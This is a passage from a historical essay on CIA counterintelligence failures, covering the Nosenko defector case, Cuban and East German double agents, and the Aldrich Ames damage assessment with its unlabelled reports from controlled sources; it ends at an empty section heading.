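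According to the transcript, for instance, Nosenko said he had personally recruited an American professor in Bulgaria, but on the tape he said he had advised the Bulgarians on how to do it. When he corrected the story in 1964, his interrogators accused him of changing it, and later papers repeated the accusation even after the tape had proved him right. He had also said that he attended a naval preparatory school named after Frunze, a Soviet commander. His interrogators knew only of the Frunze naval academy, and when he denied attending it, they recorded the denial as an admission that he had lied.

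The division also judged Nosenko's knowledge against a mistaken idea of his job. Nosenko said he had been deputy chief of the section working against the American embassy, and Bagley drew up a list of duties he believed any deputy chief must have had. None of the other defectors Bagley relied on had been a regular member of the Second Chief Directorate. The Russian title, *zamestitel*, also did not necessarily mean second in command. It was closer to "assistant", and a Soviet office might have several. Nosenko said much the same, but his interrogators treated this as more evidence that he had not held the post.

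Nosenko had invented the recall telegram, exaggerated his rank and claimed awards he did not have. He often drank during the 1962 meetings and may have boasted about his part in operations he had only heard of. A genuine source who lies to seem more important can easily look like a controlled source with a badly prepared cover story, and the interrogators had no written criteria for telling the two apart.

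### The reviews, 1965 to 1977

The first dissenters inside the CIA had little effect. A psychologist who interviewed Nosenko in May 1965 concluded that Nosenko was who he said he was and that his life story was essentially true. The psychologist later said Murphy had warned him that such doubts might make him a suspect too. Another officer, Leonard McCoy, wrote 31 pages arguing that Nosenko had damaged Soviet intelligence more than all the other KGB defectors combined. He sent Helms a copy without authorisation in April 1966.

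Helms became director that summer and told Murphy to finish the case within about sixty days, a deadline he later extended to the end of the year. He still preferred to hand Nosenko back to the Soviet Union, which would probably have executed him if he was a genuine defector. The division completed a report of about a thousand pages in February 1967, concluding that the KGB had sent Nosenko and that he had never held the posts he claimed. Helms then asked his deputy, Admiral Rufus Taylor, to review the case afresh. Taylor later said he could not work out what Nosenko's mission was supposed to be, and that nobody who believed in it could tell him.

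The CIA's Office of Security took charge of Nosenko in October 1967 and moved him to a comfortable house. Its officers had never received full transcripts of the interrogations and had worked from summaries written by the people accusing him. They interviewed him for up to two and a half hours a day, six days a week, recorded the sessions and asked him to write his own account. By mid-November they had made or were preparing about a thousand pages of material. In August 1968 he took another polygraph test.

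The Office of Security reported on 1 October 1968 that Nosenko had held the positions he described, that the KGB had not sent him and that his lies were no longer important. The FBI, which had interviewed him separately, had reached the same conclusion on 20 September. It found that the new interviews had invalidated most of the conclusions the CIA had used to discredit him. Hart's team spent about six months on the case from 1976 and decided he had been genuine from the beginning.

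These three verdicts are strong evidence, though they are not fully independent. The FBI relied partly on the CIA's new polygraph test, and Hart's team reviewed the 1968 work without repeating its check of everything Nosenko had said. But the 1968 investigators had questioned Nosenko again, and Hart's team showed in detail how the original case had gone wrong. Nosenko became an American citizen and a paid CIA consultant, and in 1972 the agency gave him about $87,000 in back pay, most of it for the years he spent in its cells.

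### What the suspicion cost

The suspicion spread from Nosenko to anyone who agreed with him. Intelligence officers normally trust a report more when a second source confirms it, but if the KGB was directing all its defectors and volunteers as one deception, the confirmation could be part of the plan. By November 1964 Bagley was telling Helms that many other important sources were Soviet provocations and that the CIA's whole counter-intelligence effort might be worthless. Nikolay Artamonov, a Soviet naval defector, recognised Nosenko from a photograph as a schoolmate. He remembered some of the schools and dates differently, so the interrogators used his memories against Nosenko. They also began to suspect Artamonov because he had supported Nosenko's claimed identity.

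The later chapters of Hart's CIA study describe two opportunities that the division missed or at least handled timidly. Nosenko suggested recruiting two of his friends, Vladimir Suslov, a senior United Nations official in New York, and Vasiliy Vakhrushev, a Soviet diplomat in Paris. Other sources independently described both men as vulnerable. In July 1964 the division argued that this agreement supported its suspicion that the KGB was offering them as bait. It occasionally tried to pursue the two men afterwards, but Hart could not tell how seriously. He concluded that nobody knows how many other agents and defectors the CIA might have gained in those years.

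Nosenko had also supplied names or leads for about 238 Americans of interest to the KGB, about 200 other foreigners in 36 countries and perhaps 2,000 KGB officers. In 1968 the Office of Security wrote that hardly anyone had tried to use the information on the officers. The FBI recommended a thorough re-examination of every case in which the belief that Nosenko was false had influenced a decision. Such a review would have assessed the damage caused by the CIA's own suspicion, covering good reports that it had discarded. There is no public evidence that anyone completed one. Hart was instructed to identify unused leads, but he judged that this was not feasible.

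The search for the mole whom Golitsyn had described did lasting harm to CIA officers. Waller told Senate committee staff in August 1977 that unsubstantiated suspicions based on Golitsyn's theories had damaged several careers. He gave no names, but David Wise's *Molehunt* (1992) identified some of the officers, including Peter Karlow, whom the CIA forced out in 1963 after Golitsyn said that the mole's name began with K, and Paul Garbler, the agency's first station chief in Moscow, who was later posted to Trinidad. In 1980 Congress passed a law allowing the agency to compensate people whose careers it had unfairly damaged.

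Taking part in the argument over Nosenko could also harm an officer's career. Richards Heuer, an operations officer, feared in 1975 that his position in the affair would block his promotion, according to *Remembering Richards J Heuer*, an article in the CIA's journal. He considered retiring, then moved to analysis and later wrote a standard book on errors of judgement in intelligence.

### The case that remained against Nosenko

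Angleton's staff never accepted the 1968 verdict. In January 1969 it argued that believing Nosenko meant rejecting Golitsyn, whom it called the only proven reliable source on the KGB for the years in question. The argument assumed that Golitsyn was either right about everything or wrong about everything. But Golitsyn had confirmed that Nosenko was a KGB officer and supported some of Nosenko's claims about his career. That embarrassed Murphy's division, whose report denied that Nosenko had held any of the posts he claimed.

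Bagley made a better argument in *Spy Wars* (2007). He argued that Nosenko's information overlapped with Golitsyn's leads too often to be a coincidence, and that it steered investigators away from more dangerous spies. He also thought the KGB could give up the agents Nosenko exposed with little loss, since they were no longer useful or the West was already close to them. On this view, Nosenko's lies about his rank and his recall to Moscow were part of a cover story, and his ignorance of matters he should have known showed that someone else had written it. Bagley said that conversations with retired KGB officers after the Cold War had strengthened his belief.

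Much of the argument concerned Pyotr Popov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who spied for the CIA from 1953 until the KGB arrested him in 1959. Nosenko said that the KGB had discovered Popov by following an American diplomat who posted a letter to him in Moscow. Bagley came to believe that a mole had betrayed Popov and that the KGB had sent Nosenko to hide this. In 1962, Golitsyn had also said that surveillance of an American officer in Moscow led the KGB to Popov, although he named a different officer. Hart found that a memorandum of April 1963 omitted Golitsyn's account. In June 1964, after reading the CIA's own files on Popov, Golitsyn gave a completely different explanation, which his supporters relied on.

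Some doubts about Nosenko have outlasted the theory. The House committee that reinvestigated Kennedy's murder questioned him in 1978 and concluded that he had lied about Oswald, but it could not decide whether he was a genuine defector. Evidence from the Soviet side mostly favours him. Mitrokhin's notes from the KGB archive describe Nosenko as a traitor the KGB was trying to track down.

Hart also argued that the operation his opponents imagined was improbable, because there was no record of the Soviet Union successfully infiltrating a major Western government with an acknowledged Soviet citizen. That argument is weaker now than it was in 1977, because ten years later the KGB used one of its own officers, Zhomov, to deceive the CIA. But Zhomov stayed in Moscow, whereas Nosenko spent the rest of his life in the United States, where he could have revealed any operation that had sent him there.

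### Cuba and East Germany

In 1987 Florentino Aspillaga, a Cuban intelligence officer, defected to the CIA and revealed that about four dozen of the agents it had recruited in Cuba had been working for Havana. Reuters' *Fidel Castro, spy master, bedeviled U.S* (2012), an article about a book by the former CIA analyst Brian Latell, says that Castro personally managed these double agents over almost three decades. Later in 1987 Cuban state television broadcast a documentary about 27 of them, showing the communications and photographic equipment the CIA had given them. Aspillaga had already revealed the deception, so the Cubans had little left to protect.

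After East Germany's communist government fell in 1989, Markus Wolf, who had run foreign espionage for the Stasi, the country's security service, wrote in his memoirs that by the late 1980s every CIA agent in East Germany had either been turned or had worked for the Stasi from the start. Two other Stasi officers, Klaus Eichner and Andreas Dobbert, wrote in 2009 that they had failed to place an agent inside the CIA but had detected every one of its operations on East German territory. To plant double agents, Wolf's service identified a CIA officer in West Germany who was recruiting East Germans and sent him people to recruit.

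Benjamin Fischer, a former chief historian of the CIA, brought these cases together in a journal article. The Washington Free Beacon's *CIA Fooled by Massive Cold War Double-Agent Failure* reports his figure of nearly 100 false recruits in East Germany, Cuba, the Soviet Union and later Russia. If four dozen were Cuban, that leaves about fifty for the other countries. The report gives no separate total for East Germany, so "all" there may have been a fairly small number. It also gives the length of the Cuban deception as forty years, which cannot be right, because Castro had been in power for only 28 years when Aspillaga defected.

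Wolf and his colleagues had a motive to boast, and a security service cannot count the spies it failed to detect. Fischer had also quarrelled with the CIA and sued it in 1996, claiming that it had mistreated him for criticising its handling of the Ames case. He was unusually ready to suspect deception, and in a letter to a newspaper, Fischer (2015) called Adolf Tolkachev a figment of the KGB's creation. Tolkachev was a Soviet engineer who had given the CIA many secret radar designs, and most historians of the case consider him one of its best genuine sources. But the main finding about Cuba and East Germany does not depend on Fischer or the Stasi. Robert Gates, a former director of the CIA, acknowledged that double agents had duped the agency in both countries, and Bobby Ray Inman, a former deputy director, said that the fiasco had lasted more than twenty years.

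The CIA has not published the tests it gave these agents. Cuban officials have boasted that some of theirs passed CIA polygraph examinations. The agents must also have reported accurately often enough for the CIA to keep them. Wolf wrote that his people were delivering "carefully selected information and disinformation", and the CIA later argued that its controlled agents had provided some good intelligence. They had, but the deception worked by mixing accurate information with false.

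Fischer partly blamed the CIA's reliance on volunteers, whom a hostile service can easily supply. But refusing volunteers would have been a poor remedy because, as Hart found, almost all the people who gave the CIA important secret information from inside the Soviet bloc before 1970 had volunteered. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who was among the most valuable, had to make repeated approaches before the Americans and British would work with him.

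Very little is known about any review of what the Cuban and East German agents had reported. Fischer wrote that the CIA dismissed the failure as insignificant, that congressional committees did not press it to change how it vetted agents, and that no serious inquiry followed. The agency has not published a list of the reports or said whether it told recipients to disregard them. A review would have been a large task, because some of the reports were decades old and analysts would have used them in later papers alongside material from other sources. After Aldrich Ames was arrested, the CIA did at least count some of the reports it had issued from controlled Soviet sources.

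Fischer exaggerated when he claimed that everything the CIA knew about East Germany from 1961 to 1989 was what Wolf wanted it to know. The United States also had satellite photographs, intercepted messages and diplomats, though these could seldom show what East German leaders were planning. According to the Washington Free Beacon, Fischer pointed out that the CIA had no advance warning that East Germany would build the Berlin Wall in 1961, and that in 1989 it learned from cable television that the Wall was coming down.

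### Why a good record does not clear a source

An example with invented numbers shows why accuracy is weak evidence that a source is genuine. Suppose a service initially thinks a new source is as likely to be genuine as controlled. Genuine sources make honest mistakes, so assume that 95% of their checkable reports are correct. The other side gives controlled sources mostly true material, so assume that 90% of theirs are correct.

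The new source then sends ten checkable reports, and all are correct. A genuine source would do this about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰) and a controlled one about 35% of the time (0.90¹⁰), so a genuine source is about 1.7 times as likely to produce this record. The odds that he is genuine therefore rise from even (50%) to about 1.7 to 1 (63%).

He would need about 55 correct reports in a row to reach 95%, and few sources send that many that can be checked. A wrong report changes the odds more than a correct one. On these figures a controlled source is twice as likely as a genuine one to get a report wrong, so one mistake halves the odds that he is genuine. Nine correct reports and one wrong one leave the probability at about 45%, slightly below where it started.

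A service that has just learned that all its earlier agents in a country were controlled should put the chance that its next recruit there is genuine below 50%. If it starts at 10%, ten correct reports raise the probability only to about 16%.

The calculation rests on two assumptions that favour the service. The first is that each report is a separate test, although the other side can see which facts are easy to check and make sure those are true. The second is that a controlled source is wrong more often than a genuine one. If the other side keeps his accuracy at 95%, his record is no evidence at all. Even a perfect record covers only what the service has been able to check, and a service usually runs a source to learn things it cannot check.

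By the same arithmetic, a report that seriously hurts the other side can count for much more. If 30% of genuine sources would provide one, but only 3% of controlled sources would, one such report multiplies the odds that a source is genuine by ten, raising an even chance to about 91%. McCoy judged Nosenko by whether his information had seriously hurt the Soviets. Nosenko's leads had exposed Robert Johnson, an American sergeant who had given the KGB secret documents from a courier vault near Paris. They had also helped the Americans find 52 microphones in their Moscow embassy, 42 of them still working.

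Bagley and Angleton, in effect, disputed the 3% figure. If the KGB was willing to sacrifice almost anything to protect its moles, a controlled source would be nearly as likely as a genuine one to provide damaging information, and Nosenko's leads would prove very little. They could have tested this claim about KGB behaviour case by case, by asking how much each disclosure had damaged the KGB and whether it had already expected the loss. The Vassall lead did less damage than it seemed to, since Golitsyn had already pointed towards Vassall. The embassy microphones are harder for the theory to explain. Golitsyn had mentioned them too, but his information was so vague that the State Department did nothing for two years. Nosenko's more precise account persuaded it to act.

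### How the mistakes ended

The CIA officially held its mistaken view of Nosenko from the summer of 1962 until October 1968. Angleton held it until the director, William Colby, forced him out in December 1974, and Bagley held it until his death in 2014. Helms began to correct the error when he took the case away from the people who had built it. New evidence helped, but the most useful correction came from the original tapes, which had been available from the start and showed that Nosenko had not said many of the things his interrogators called lies.

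The CIA was deceived about its agents for much longer in Cuba (almost thirty years) and East Germany (at least twenty). It learned the truth about Cuba because Aspillaga defected, and about East Germany only after the state that had been running the agents collapsed. The agency did not discover either deception by checking its agents' reports.

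## Aldrich Ames: which sources were lost or turned, 1994 to 1995

Unlike Philby's investigators, the officers who reviewed Aldrich Ames's treason had a spy in prison who had agreed to answer questions, and a promise from the head of American intelligence that they could have every file they wanted. Much of the paperwork is now public, although the CIA gave the finished report only to Congress and other government agencies.

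### The losses of 1985 and 1986

In September 1983 Ames became chief of counterintelligence for the CIA's Soviet operations. His job included judging whether Soviet sources were genuine, so he could read about every CIA operation involving Soviet intelligence officers. The fullest public account of what he did next is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994). On 16 April 1985 he left an envelope at the Soviet embassy in Washington, asking for $50,000 and describing two or three Soviets who had offered to spy for the CIA. The CIA already believed that the KGB was running these volunteers, so Ames reasoned that he was giving away nothing of value. On 13 June, unprompted, he handed over five to seven pounds of CIA messages that identified more than ten of the most important CIA and FBI sources. He later said he did this partly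 to get rid of the people most likely to expose him.

The CIA learned of the arrests one at a time, and at first Edward Lee Howard's betrayal seemed to explain them. The CIA had trained Howard for a post in Moscow and dismissed him in 1983, and he probably began talking to the KGB in January 1985. He fled that September, after a defector's information led the CIA to him. But by January 1986 the CIA knew that the Soviets had arrested three of its best sources, none of whom Howard had known about. In mid-1988 CIA officers counted 16 recruited sources whom the KGB had discovered in 1985 and 1986. Howard had certainly known about three and might have known about seven more, but he could not have betrayed the other six.

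The CIA tried several other explanations. William Casey, its director, had a senior officer review the lost cases, and the officer found a weakness in each that could account for its failure. Almost any spy case contains a careless meeting or an indiscreet remark, so this method would probably have produced an explanation whether or not there was a mole. Other officers suspected that the KGB was reading the CIA's communications. They ran tests to provoke a KGB reaction and saw none. In December 1986 Clayton Lonetree, a Marine who had guarded the American embassy in Moscow, confessed to a relationship with the KGB. Investigators spent months on the theory that he had let Soviet officers into the building to read the CIA's files, but most had given it up by the end of August 1987.

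Meanwhile, the CIA was still recruiting Soviet sources, and the new ones seemed to be surviving. Some CIA officers eventually concluded that whatever had caused the losses had stopped. But KGB officers had told Ames they regretted arresting so many people at once, because the arrests put him in danger. The KGB therefore had good reason to leave later sources free even if it knew about them.

### The KGB's explanations

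KGB officers spread the word inside their own service that Howard was to blame for the arrests. They also told false stories about the arrests to Soviets whom Ames had identified as CIA sources. These sources passed the stories on in good faith, and the KGB then arrested them too. The KGB also had one prisoner contact someone in the United States so that the FBI would think he was safe.

Zhomov brought the CIA the most elaborate of these stories. *Beautiful in Another Context* (Orleans, 2025) explains why he was so convincing. The KGB was reluctant to send its own staff officers as false volunteers, because one who really defected could reveal a great deal. Zhomov was a staff officer with ten years' service who supervised the teams that followed CIA officers around Moscow. Orleans thinks Ames may have prompted the KGB to take this risk, since he eventually coached his handlers on making false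 volunteers more convincing.

Zhomov also set the rules for contact. On Friday nights Jack Downing, the CIA's chief in Moscow, was to leave his car unlocked outside a restaurant or cinema. Zhomov's KGB job gave him an excuse to search Downing's briefcase, and he would leave documents in it. This arrangement kept Downing from ever questioning him at length.

Public accounts differ slightly on when Zhomov passed his list of arrested sources. Orleans places it in June, after the false volunteers Zhomov had predicted began to appear in July 1987, so the list probably dates from June 1988. That fits the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's report that in June 1988 an unnamed KGB officer blamed five of the losses on careless work by the sources or their American handlers. CIA officers disagreed about whether the KGB officer was genuine and spent two years analysing what he told them. They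 recognised some of the KGB's stories as false, but the committee found no sign that this brought them closer to suspecting a mole.

In August 1992 a joint team of CIA and FBI officers matched deposits in Ames's bank accounts to his meetings with a Soviet diplomat. The FBI arrested him on 21 February 1994.

### Haver's instructions

As Director of Central Intelligence, R. James Woolsey ran the CIA and oversaw the other American intelligence agencies. On 10 March, seventeen days after the arrest, he ordered a damage assessment and assigned it to Richard Haver, his executive director for intelligence community affairs. Haver did not report to the CIA directorate whose sources he would be judging.

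In *Letter to Richard L. Haver from R. James Woolsey re Damage Assessment*, Woolsey (1994) asked for the work in two phases because the prosecution was pending. Haver was to start by listing the classified information to which Ames "may have had access". This suited the pretrial period because a team can compile such a list from job descriptions and file records without questioning the accused or colleagues who may testify against him. Woolsey also told Haver to coordinate closely with the prosecutors and give them the fullest possible support.

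The inventory would then be the basis for a comprehensive assessment "at an appropriate time". Woolsey wanted this to examine fully what the case meant for the CIA's work with human sources, but he asked Haver to address the harm to customers who had relied on those sources "if the evidence warrants". He did not ask anyone to warn customers in the meantime, so they could go on using reports that the CIA already had reason to doubt.

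Woolsey's letter gave Haver unusually wide powers. He could draw staff, full-time or part-time, from any organisation under Woolsey's authority, and the team was to have "complete access" to any information he thought necessary. He had to ask other departments for help, but Woolsey offered to intervene if needed. Copies of the letter went to the Pentagon, the State Department, the Department of Energy and several intelligence agencies. One went to John Deutch, then the deputy secretary of defense, who succeeded Woolsey in 1995 and presented the results.

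Deutch (1995), in *Statement to the Public on the Ames Damage Assessment*, described the team as an independent group of analysts and operations officers from across the intelligence agencies, but did not give its size or name its members. Two members, Teresa Roberts of the Defense Intelligence Agency and Lloyd Feldman, who seems to have come from the Navy, are on the attendance list in CIA's *Meeting on Support to the Ames Damage Assessment* (1995), a memorandum Roberts wrote.

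On the day he wrote to Haver, Woolsey also asked the CIA's inspector general, Frederick Hitz, to find out whether Ames's supervisors had done their jobs properly. Hitz's inquiry was separate from Haver's damage assessment, but he too had to avoid complicating the trial. Until Ames pleaded guilty, Hitz's investigators read background files and interviewed only people who would not be witnesses. In October 1995, however, Deutch used both Haver's report and a later one by Hitz when he decided which officers to discipline.

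### What Ames could have seen and what he remembered

The inventory had to cover nearly nine years in which Ames kept changing jobs. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence lists posts in Rome, in the branches for Western Europe and Czechoslovakia, and in the CIA's Counterintelligence Center, where he could read about double agents the United States was running against other services. He also sat on a promotion panel that gave him the names and personnel records of all operations officers of one grade. The files he had used for work were not a complete guide to what he had learned. Colleagues in Rome remembered him asking about cases unrelated to his duties, but none had recorded it at the time. Many of the documents he gave the KGB were copies that the CIA did not track.

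In other ways the inventory overstated the damage. After Ames returned to Washington in 1989, he mostly left documents in hiding places for the KGB to collect, and the hiding places held much less than the shopping bags he had carried out of the Rome office. In 1992 he complained to his handlers, "It was easier to simply hand over cables!" In the autumn of 1993 he copied a large number of CIA messages onto computer disks, but he did not meet the KGB in person between that November and his arrest, and the committee concluded that he had been unable to pass them on.

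Ames pleaded guilty on 28 April 1994 and was sentenced to life imprisonment. The plea agreement required him to cooperate fully, and the FBI questioned him over the following months. He told the court that he had betrayed "virtually all Soviet agents of the CIA" and of other services known to him. He admitted giving the KGB information on more than a hundred Soviet and East European cases. He had access to several hundred others and said he could not remember which of them he had passed on.

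He may have been telling the truth about his memory. In Rome he had talked to a KGB officer from Moscow for three or four hours at a time inside a Soviet compound, and by his own account he often drank heavily before and during these meetings. The Americans had no record of what he said there. After the arrest, the CIA sent a team to Moscow to speak to the Russian services, but it got no information. The FBI did find letters between Ames and the KGB, including a nine-page list of instructions from 1989 that put questions about the CIA's Soviet agents first. Such letters could help the reviewers establish what the KGB had wanted to know, but they were much less useful for finding out what Ames had said in reply.

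### How many sources there were to judge

The published totals differ because officials and journalists counted different things. The CIA's mid-1988 count of 16 sources included only fully recruited agents. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reports as many as 30 CIA and FBI operations that the KGB had discovered or that had developed problems in 1985 and 1986, some of which involved people who were useful but perhaps not recruited. A CIA memorandum of November 1986 counted 45 Soviet and East European cases with known or apparent problems. Time's *Victims of Aldrich Ames*, an extract from a book about the case, gives a total of three dozen lost agents, ten of whom the Soviets executed.

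The Los Angeles Times editorial *A Wounded Image Shadows the CIA* claimed that Soviet intelligence had "turned" at least 100 active or potential agents whom Ames had identified. This confuses the number of cases he disclosed with the number of people the KGB controlled. Some of those he named were already KGB plants. Others were dead or in prison, and the KGB could not run a source whom the CIA knew it had executed.

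The damage team cared most about sources who had kept reporting after Ames exposed them. At the meeting in January 1995, Roberts said the team would read these sources' case files and other intelligence from them to see whether this later information "had been adulterated in any way". This requires a date for each betrayal. If Ames named a source on 13 June 1985, reviewers can compare reports from before and after that day, looking for a change in subject, a source who suddenly avoids meetings, or claims that nobody can check. If he named the source at some point during three years in Rome, the comparison is much less precise, and if he does not remember naming the source at all, there may be no date to use.

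The team concentrated on reporting about the Soviet Union, Russia and Eastern Europe from January 1985 to February 1994. This period begins about three months before Ames first approached the Soviet embassy in April 1985. Roberts did not explain the start date, but Howard is thought to have met the KGB in January 1985.

### The three groups

On 2 November 1995 Walter Pincus and R. Jeffrey Smith reported in *The Washington Post* that the team had sorted the CIA's Soviet sources since the mid-1980s into three groups. The first group was sources whom Ames admitted betraying but who kept reporting. The second was sources he might have betrayed, or whom his information might have helped the Soviets identify. The third was sources whom, as far as the team could tell, neither Ames nor Moscow had exposed.

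For each source Ames admitted betraying, the team treated everything sent after the betrayal as suspect, though it accepted that some of this was probably accurate feed material. The KGB had not necessarily arrested all of them or forced them to cooperate. Some may have reported honestly for a time while their colleagues lied to them, as the KGB did when it was inventing explanations for the arrests. But the CIA had no reliable way to tell when an honest source had become a prisoner, so it was safer to distrust all his later reports.

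The strongest disagreement was over sources Ames might have betrayed. He had not confessed to naming them, and the fact that they were still free proved little, because the KGB now had reason to avoid arrests. He had also told the KGB how the CIA met and communicated with its agents, which Soviet investigators could have used to find sources whose names he never knew.

Withdrawing these sources' reports or leaving them in place could do harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there were ten sources, that the KGB controlled three, and that each had sent twenty reports since 1985. Withdrawing all 200 reports would remove the 60 tainted ones but also lose 140 genuine ones, while leaving them all in place would keep the 60 tainted ones. The reviewers could do better only by correctly identifying the three controlled sources, and a long record of accurate reports is weak evidence that a source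 can be trusted, as the arithmetic of the Nosenko case shows.

The CIA's history gave the reviewers reason to avoid both excessive suspicion, which had led the agency to imprison Nosenko, and excessive trust, which had led it to run dozens of Cuban double agents. Hitz wrote in the abstract of his 1994 report that the agency's counterintelligence work had never recovered its legitimacy after Angleton's excesses, and that some people now used the "Angleton Syndrome" as an excuse to play down counterintelligence. An officer who defended a doubtful source could accuse the reviewers of repeating Angleton's mistake, and they could answer that fear of repeating it had helped to hide Ames for nine years.

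The team considered reports from sources who seemed not to have been discovered credible, though some reviewers worried that the Soviets had found these sources too. One reason was Ames's memory. Another was that the reviewers were looking for sources Ames had betrayed, and Robert Hanssen, another traitor, had not yet been caught at the FBI. Smithsonian Magazine (2015) reports that Ames's debriefing could not explain the loss of three major sources.

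Sorting sources by whether Ames had betrayed them was also a poor way to find plants like Zhomov, who were never genuine sources for him to betray. Orleans reports that Ames's coaching may have been good enough for at least a few later plants to pass as genuine. To find them, the reviewers would have had to re-examine each source's bona fides from his first contact, even without any sign that Ames had mentioned him.

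### From draft to delivery

As of January 1995, the team planned to have a draft ready by 1 May so that the Defense Intelligence Agency and the armed services could comment before it became final. On 16 May, Combest (1995), who chaired the House intelligence committee, wrote in his statement *Aldrich Ames Spy Case* that the committee expected a full briefing later in the year. The committee had a particular interest in the result because three months earlier the CIA's acting director, Admiral William Studeman, had admitted that the agency broke the law by failing to tell Congress about the losses of 1985 and 1986.

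Deutch presented the finished assessment to the House and Senate intelligence committees on 31 October 1995, twenty months after the arrest and almost six months after the date planned for the draft. He said the work had taken a year and a half, which is the time since Ames's guilty plea, so the delay before the plea accounts for only about two of the twenty months.

Deutch endorsed the report and sent it to other government agencies so they could limit the damage. He also made public what he called its most troubling finding, that the CIA had given customers some of the most sensitive reports without telling them it knew or suspected that the KGB controlled the sources. The report remained classified, and on 10 November the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that House and Senate leaders contradicted each other about how much of the sources' information had been genuine. Deutch released more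 of the findings in December, according to the Los Angeles Times article *CIA Chief Gives New Details on Damage Done by Ames* (1995).

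## Aldrich Ames: which reports and conclusions were affected, 1995

Once Haver's team had identified the Soviet sources Ames had betrayed or might have betrayed, it had to find out how American officials had used those sources' reports. The CIA's case files contained the reports but not the decisions other departments had made after reading them. So in January 1995, almost a year after Ames's arrest, the team asked the Department of Defense which reports had mattered to it.

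### Asking the customers

On 12 January Teresa Roberts, a member of the team, met officials from the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force. She asked them to list the Blue Border reports, the CIA's most restricted reports from human sources, that had a major impact on their organisations during the years under review, along with any equally important "sensitive memoranda". In her CIA memorandum of the meeting, Roberts wrote that the team needed only the reports that had affected programmes, policies or doctrine, not every report the departments had used. She suggested looking at major weapons purchases and policy decisions.

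Pentagon staff had already drawn up lists of Blue Border reports and memoranda, and specialists were picking out the important ones. An official would then send each organisation's answers, unaltered, to the CIA. If one of the chosen reports came from a source Ames had betrayed, the team would go back to the customer, ask what effect the report had had, and include the answer in the final assessment.

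The specialists chose the important reports before the team told them which sources it doubted, so they could not easily leave one out to avoid admitting that a false source had misled them. But they knew the request was about Ames, and a department that had spent heavily on a weapon had little reason to volunteer that a spy's report had helped justify it.

The method also relied on memory. Someone at the meeting pointed out that reports were sometimes hard to recognise by title, but after discussing the problem the group decided to carry on as planned. Because military officers change posts every few years, a specialist in 1995 might be looking at the title of a 1986 report that had persuaded someone else. Even the original reader might not know which of the many documents he had read had changed his mind.

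Reports that reached decision-makers indirectly were even harder to find. In the invented example of Marsh, the defence minister read an estimate but never saw the colonel's report behind it, so his staff could truthfully say they had never used that report. Roberts's request for memoranda may have caught some cases like this. But she asked only about major impact, so she was likely to miss a long series of minor reports that together led analysts to overestimate Soviet weapons. A hostile service that controls several sources can spread a false impression across their reports.

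The answers went to the CIA's Central Eurasian Division, the successor to the Soviet division that had issued the reports. The team needed the division's help because Blue Border material could be sent only through restricted channels, and the division held the records linking each report to a source. But this meant the division helped review its own work.

In March 1995 Hitz, the inspector general, told a Harvard Law School audience that the assessment would come out in five to six months and would sicken them, according to The Harvard Crimson's *CIA Investigator Predicts More Ames Fallout*. Deutch presented it to Congress about seven months later.

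### Ninety-five reports without a warning

The team identified about 900 reports from 1985 to 1994 and found that many came from sources under Moscow's control. The CIA's rules allowed officers to pass on information from a double agent as long as the report made clear that the source was questionable, and some of the 900 did carry a warning. Such reports can still be useful to a customer who knows that the source is controlled, because even a lie may show what the other side wants him to believe.

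The CIA had sent out 95 reports without a proper warning. According to Deutch's breakdown, which the Los Angeles Times reported in December 1995, 35 came from sources the agency believed were controlled and 60 from sources it only suspected were. That is roughly one in ten of the 900, but the proportion is weak evidence about the CIA's reporting from Moscow as a whole, because the team looked for reports that customers considered important. It also did not fully review every report from the doubtful sources, so the number of unlabelled reports may have been higher.

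Public accounts differ on how many of these reports reached presidents. On 9 November Arlen Specter, the Republican chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, said eleven had. He said most went to Ronald Reagan and George Bush, and at least one to Bill Clinton just before he took office in January 1993, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Linked to at Least 35 Suspect Reports*. A month later Deutch said at least three had gone to the president, one from a source the CIA believed was controlled and two from sources it suspected.

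Deutch said "at least," so his figure is compatible with Specter's higher one. The two men may have been counting different things, since one memorandum to a president can draw on several reports. They may also have disagreed about what counted as a warning. Specter said that some reports indicated the source's doubtful status in the version sent to other agencies but not in the president's. These explanations are guesses, because the CIA did not publish the list of reports.

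### Why officers left the warnings out

Customers depend on the short description of the source that a reports officer adds when he edits a raw report. If he leaves out a suspicion that the KGB controls the source, nobody who handles the report later can add it.

Intelligence officials blamed most of the unlabelled reports on a few reports officers in the Soviet division, especially its retired chief reports officer. They first said he had sent out 16 reports from double agents without disclosing their source. Specter raised the number to 27, which would be most of the 35 reports from sources thought to be controlled but less than a third of all 95. Press reports said his successors continued to leave out warnings after the CIA removed him from the job, so his judgement alone cannot explain the failure.

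The officers reportedly thought much of the information was genuine. They feared that if they revealed their doubts, customers would argue about the source and ignore valuable intelligence. Specter said they believed they had screened out the disinformation. But they could remove only the falsehoods they recognised, and without a warning, customers could not decide for themselves how much weight each report deserved.

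Demand for the reports was also strong. One intelligence source described constant requests from the Pentagon's research and weapons-buying staffs for raw intelligence on the Soviet military as quickly as possible. Fischer, the former CIA historian, argued that the Soviet division still needed sources and had to keep producing reports. After the arrests of 1985 and 1986, it would have had far less to send if it had stopped using the sources it doubted.

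In a 1988 case, CIA officers argued over whether some Soviet military documents from suspected double agents were authentic. Richard Kerr, who was the agency's deputy director in 1991, later confirmed that the CIA had sent the documents to the Pentagon anyway. According to *The Washington Post*, nobody told the Pentagon about the argument.

In *The CIA*, a newspaper essay written soon after Deutch's announcement, the journalist Thomas Powers proposed a less innocent explanation. He argued that if secret reports from Moscow had suddenly stopped, the president would have asked why, and the CIA would have had to admit that it had lost its best Soviet spies and did not know how. In his view, the agency kept the reports coming to hide the losses. Powers conceded that there was no proof that would stand up in court, and he did not expect the directors to have written any of it down.

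Three former directors, William Webster, Robert Gates and James Woolsey, had protested to Deutch the day before he testified. They said they had not known about the tainted reports and could not have known that the Soviet sources were controlled before they understood what had gone wrong in 1985 and 1986. This defence is weaker for the agency as a whole, because the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Activities* (1997) dates the CIA's suspicions about tainted sources to as early as 1986. It also cites a March 1991 report in which the inspector general made important criticisms of counterintelligence in the Soviet division. The former directors said they had never seen that report and that it had not highlighted the problem, though a CIA spokesman confirmed that Webster's office had received it.

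The public evidence suggests that reports officers overrated their ability to tell true information from false, and that managers did not check them. It supports this simpler explanation better than Powers's. A few officers may also have wanted to hide the losses, but nobody has produced evidence that a director ordered anyone to hide them.

### The conclusions affected

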